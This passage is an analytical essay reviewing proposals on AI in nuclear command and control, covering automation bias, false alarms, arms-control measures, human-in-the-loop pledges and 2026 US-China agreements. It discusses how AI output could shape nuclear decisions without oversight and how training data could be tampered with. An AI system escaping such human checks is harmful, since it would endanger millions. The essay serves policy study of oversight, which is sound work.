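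For this to happen, machines on both sides would need authority to order at least some military moves by themselves. They would not need authority to launch nuclear weapons, because alerts and conventional strikes might frighten the other side enough. Bugos, less precisely, describes lethal autonomous weapons moving up the "escalation ladder" after governments have shifted nuclear decisions to machines, which conflates two kinds of system. Klare warns about the software that interprets the crisis.

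### The false alarm of 1983

Humans can interrupt such a process. Bugos gives the example of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly suspected a computer error in September 1983, when the Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. According to Bugos, he chose not to report the attack to his superiors. In Klare's 2020 article, however, Petrov waited and then told them that he thought the alarm was false. Bugos cites Klare's later report for the episode, and that report's chapter on nuclear command grew out of the 2020 article.

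Bugos uses the incident to explain automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when it is wrong. She argues that if Petrov had accepted the computer's report and passed it on, his superiors would probably have retaliated. She gives no evidence for this, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. But her point about automation bias holds, because adding people to a chain of command provides little protection if they all trust the computer.

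People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine that is right. Bugos mentions this danger but does not apply it to Petrov's decision in 1983. Had the missiles been real, his screen would have shown the same data, and his hesitation would have used up some of the few minutes that Soviet leaders had. A person in his position needs an independent way to check the warning. One correct guess does not show how often people guess correctly, and the computer he doubted was much simpler than modern AI.

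A false alarm in the United States supports Bugos's concern more directly. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a working warning computer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher who advised her project, thinks an AI system combining all the data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the sensor data that an actual attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognize the false alarm, and an officer who saw only the computer's output would have had the same problem as the AI system.

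### The case for AI in nuclear command

Bugos concedes that the technologies could also make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning and giving leaders a clearer picture of a fast-moving crisis. They could also help inspectors verify agreements and keep human operators out of danger. She gives these benefits only a few lines because she chose to write about risks, so one cannot tell from the report whether AI would do more harm than good.

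Supporters of automation in NC3 point to the same lack of time that worries Bugos. Klare's 2020 article summarises their argument that AI could sort data quickly, tell false alarms from real attacks and offer commanders a list of responses. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further, suggesting that the United States might need a system with predetermined responses that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself. Shanahan rejected that idea outright.

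Lin's defence is narrower and more convincing. He rejects handing the launch decision to a computer and says that nobody has seriously proposed it, which is true only if Lowther and McGiffin's proposal was not serious. He sees AI as another way of programming computers, which nuclear forces already use everywhere. AI could predict when missile parts will fail, or plan a cruise missile's route long before a war. It could also strengthen human control by flagging warning signs about people who work with nuclear weapons, or by recognising authorised staff from the way they walk.

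Lin proposes several tests for such uses. The risk is lower when mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review the output, and there is a clear right answer to compare it with. The risk is also lower if companies already use something similar, if the rest of the system can run without the AI, and if a separate safeguard can limit the damage from a failure. Predicting worn-out parts passes most of these tests.

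Using AI to judge a missile attack in six minutes fails the most important of these conditions. A mistake could kill millions, nobody has time for a proper review, and the question of an enemy's intent has no clear answer that a system could check. As Klare pointed out, developers also have no real data on the signs of a surprise nuclear attack to train the system on. Lin's defence therefore doesn't refute Bugos's central example, but it does show that her category of "AI-enabled capabilities" is too broad to guide a decision about any particular system.

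Lin also thinks AI could resolve conflicting warning signals faster, giving a president more time to think. The most defensible use in Bugos's scenario is probably a system that can flag a warning as possibly false but cannot recommend a response. It would sometimes flag a warning of a real attack, but a country with missile submarines at sea can survive a late response more easily than a mistaken launch.

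## The measures she proposed for military AI and what followed

A government can restrict the AI in its own warning systems, but its safety also depends on rivals' software, which it cannot inspect. In the last chapter of her 2023 report, Bugos sets out what she calls a tool kit of measures that governments could take, alone or together, to address this. The near-term measures, achievable at once or within five years, are hotlines, shared definitions, norms, unilateral declarations, and confidence-building measures (joint steps without legal force, such as data exchanges). The long-term measures, which would take ten years or more, are more formal agreements between countries, though these need not be legally binding either.

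She wants governments to take several modest steps at the same time rather than wait for one comprehensive treaty. The six technologies she discusses are at different stages, so no single agreement would suit them all. Hypersonic weapons fit fairly easily into the language of US-Russian treaties, but governments have not yet agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

She also expects small steps to lead to larger ones, and her best example is the effort to end destructive missile tests against satellites. The United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct them. Seven other countries made the same promise in the following months, and in December more than 150 voted for a UN resolution calling on all countries to do so. Bugos thinks this could end in a treaty. But other countries would notice a broken promise on satellite tests because they can track the debris, whereas a country that secretly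 added AI to its nuclear command system would leave no such evidence.

Bugos lists goals for the measures, such as slowing the pace of war and keeping people in charge of decisions. She mostly does not say which measure would reduce which of her four risks.

### Hotlines, definitions and norms

Hotlines came up repeatedly in the workshops as a priority for all the technologies, not only AI. They reduce uncertainty by letting a leader ask what a rival's forces are doing before assuming the worst. Washington and Moscow set one up within months of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and later opened a military line to avoid clashes in Syria. Bugos concedes that a hotline works only if the other side answers. Even a prompt answer might come too late in a "flash war" between machines, so a hotline would be more useful for a slower failure, such as a drone that strays towards a missile base.

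After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel resembles what Bugos recommended, but hotlines are an old idea and there is no sign that her report influenced this one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

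Shared definitions are meant to reduce misunderstanding. American and Russian negotiators had found that even "warhead" could mean different things to each side. Bugos admits that AI is harder to define because it has so many military uses and could end up in almost any weapon, which would upset any agreed definition. She argues that governments need to understand a technology before they can control it, so trying to define it is useful even if the wording stays imperfect. She would let officials and outside experts work on definitions in parallel. In 2026, according to the White House, the United States and China agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, but this does not settle which systems an agreement would cover.

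Norms are shared standards of responsible behaviour. For AI, Bugos suggests a requirement for meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, rules on who is accountable for them, and standards for their quality and use. These most directly address the risk of a shrinking human role. Sceptics in the workshops repeatedly doubted that countries would respect norms in wartime. Others replied that norms create a common understanding and make it possible to identify a country that behaves irresponsibly. That is a reasonable defence of having norms, but it doesn't answer the objection, because knowing who broke a norm would not help much if it failed during a nuclear crisis.

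### Testing, dialogue and time to decide

Some of Bugos's proposals require no international agreement. Each country could develop new methods for testing and validating AI-enabled weapons, mainly to prevent false alarms and other errors. She notes that China, Russia and the United States all have an interest in early-warning systems that work, whoever owns them, because one country's false alarm could destroy the others too. This is one of her better arguments because it gives rivals a reason to share safety methods.

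It is hard to know whether a test shows how a system will perform in real use. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Klare and Xiaodon Liang describe a warning system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It could learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, do well on similar tests, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. An adversary might also have tampered with the training data.

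Bugos also proposes regular talks among American, Russian and Chinese scientists, inside and outside government. They would discuss AI safety and standards, the AI that each country might add to its NC3, and large general-purpose models. They would also discuss how to keep a model controllable, and interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its output. The talks would reduce uncertainty and the incentive for arms racing. Interpretability would be easier to discuss than NC3 because scientists already publish research on it, while what a country puts into its NC3 is among its most closely guarded secrets.

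Bugos proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) exchange their general strategies on military AI, again to prevent misperception. Her model is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, public since 2012. She suggests that Russia explain, without revealing secrets, when its automated nuclear control system, "Dead Hand", would order a launch. Russia could publish a false or incomplete account, and nobody could check it against the software. Bugos concedes that verification is often technically or politically impossible, but thinks that unverified measures can still make miscalculation less likely. She also thinks that AI may eventually provide new tools for verification.

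Washington and Beijing have begun a dialogue on AI. The White House said in September 2026 that it would meet by November, and on 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that it had started. The dialogue is between governments and covers AI in general, so it is higher-level and less specific than the exchange among scientists that Bugos wanted. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely anytime soon, because both countries treat AI as central to their economic and military competition.

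The proposal with the largest potential effect is to give up launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them in their silos. Bugos argues that giving up this option would leave leaders more time to verify an attack, and she suggests that the United States also consider cutting or eliminating its silo-based missiles. Though the proposal has little to do with AI itself, a president with more time would have less need for a machine to interpret six minutes of radar data.

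She lists this with the near-term measures but calls it "more remote", and AI could make it even harder to achieve. Klare and Liang expect that a country might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning if its mobile missiles become easier to find.

### Poseidon and the French proposal

The long-term measures leave open what an agreement on AI would limit. Bugos uses the example of Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, which has autonomous functions. A future US-Russian treaty could treat Poseidon like any other nuclear weapon and count each one as a deployed strategic warhead, or it could regulate the AI inside it. She calls this an important debate among experts and doesn't choose a side in the report, although in her 2022 brief she had already proposed bringing Poseidon under a warhead limit.

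A warhead limit would be much easier to verify than a pledge about human control, because inspectors can count torpedoes but would have to trust that nobody changed the software after they left. But the limit would not make a Poseidon any safer to operate, since torpedoes would count the same whether or not they need a human order to attack. A treaty could include both measures, with only the number open to inspection. New START expired without a successor, however, so there is no treaty to add either one to.

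Bugos describes a two-tier French proposal for autonomous weapons. Countries would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous features. The proposal is based on the premise that militaries will not give up autonomy altogether, and it limits the ban to the weapons that most reduce the human role.

The ban's scope depends on what "entirely outside human control" means. A person still has to switch on a lethal autonomous weapon, and if that counts as control, the ban covers almost nothing. Otherwise it covers every such weapon, and the military powers would probably refuse it. The long-term measures therefore have the same problem with definitions as the near-term ones.

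A suggestion from the workshops avoids part of this problem by regulating what machines visibly do. For example, countries could agree not to send drones over missile silos or underwater near places where nuclear-armed submarines may be. A rival could observe at least some violations without seeing the code. Bugos also considers adding drones and autonomous weapons to existing arrangements, such as the 42-country Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use technology, but these arrangements lack effective enforcement and tend to alienate countries outside them.

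France had made its proposal in a UN expert group that agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 and, by Bugos's account, had produced little since. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, seven countries led by Brazil and Austria, among others, proposed starting such negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording.

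Even a binding agreement might have done little about nuclear escalation, Bugos's main concern. Klare and Liang wrote in 2024 that these talks mostly deal with violations of the laws of war and pay much less attention to escalation. They proposed adding a rule that autonomous weapons must switch themselves off if they lose radio contact with their controllers, partly to prevent accidental strikes on a rival's nuclear forces.

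### Promises of human control

Governments have made more progress on a simple promise that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the information behind it.

In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration with similar language on the responsible military use of AI and invited other countries to sign it. Bugos thought it inadequate on its own but useful for building consensus. The final version omitted the nuclear clause. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the deleted wording and says that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons at all. In 2024 Klare and Liang still described the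 declaration as recommending human involvement in all nuclear decisions, but Shanahan's account is more reliable because he compared the two versions.

In April 2023, a month before Bugos's report, Senator Edward Markey and three House members tried to write the promise into law by introducing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a weaker measure, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

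In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first of these promises to include one of America's nuclear rivals. It was non-binding, and it was narrower than the Pentagon's policy because it covered the decision itself but not the information used to make it. Bugos had joined the State Department ten months earlier, but there is no public record of her having a role in the agreement.

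Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, according to one official. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the limit as applying to "major" military actions. The difference matters because a drone attack on a single vehicle would fall under the first version but probably not the second. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

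### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Shanahan supports the promise of human control but thinks it can distract from a harder problem. The American military divides nuclear command into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring events, deciding, and directing the forces to act. Having a human make the final decision puts a person in the deciding function, but AI may already have influenced the planning and monitoring that came before it.

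AI output can pass through several steps before it influences a nuclear decision. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many non-nuclear sensors and networks also feed information into the nuclear enterprise. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for a conventional operation, and another office might copy the summary into a broader assessment that nuclear planners rely on. Even with a human in the loop at every step, nobody would have a reason to check the original, so the president could act on an error in the summary without knowing that AI was involved.

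Shanahan therefore wants intelligence officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants detailed studies of the conventional systems around NC3 and strict limits on AI agents, which can act across networks without a person directing each step. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech at an ACA event, he said that a year of progress in AI had made the risks worse. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, so people may trust them more.

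Secrecy makes it hard to know how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Klare and Liang wrote in 2024 that the three largest powers were already installing AI-powered decision support there. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision-making. That fits poorly with a quotation in his own article, in which the head of US Strategic Command promises to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan's argument about indirect influence holds whichever account is right.

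Klare and Liang's main remedy is to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a software error from passing directly between them. Automation bias would weaken the safeguard, and the extra step would take time.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or ways to hold each other to account. He proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, as well as independent audits and regular reports by military officials. He also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, much as Bugos did in 2023. Kimball was her director and reviewed her report, so their agreement is not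 surprising.

Audits would address the complaint that promises about software can't be checked, but Kimball doesn't say who would carry them out. An auditor from a rival country would need access to secrets that no nuclear power is likely to share. A domestic auditor with the right clearance is more realistic and could catch dangerous uses of AI early, though rivals would still have to take the results on trust.
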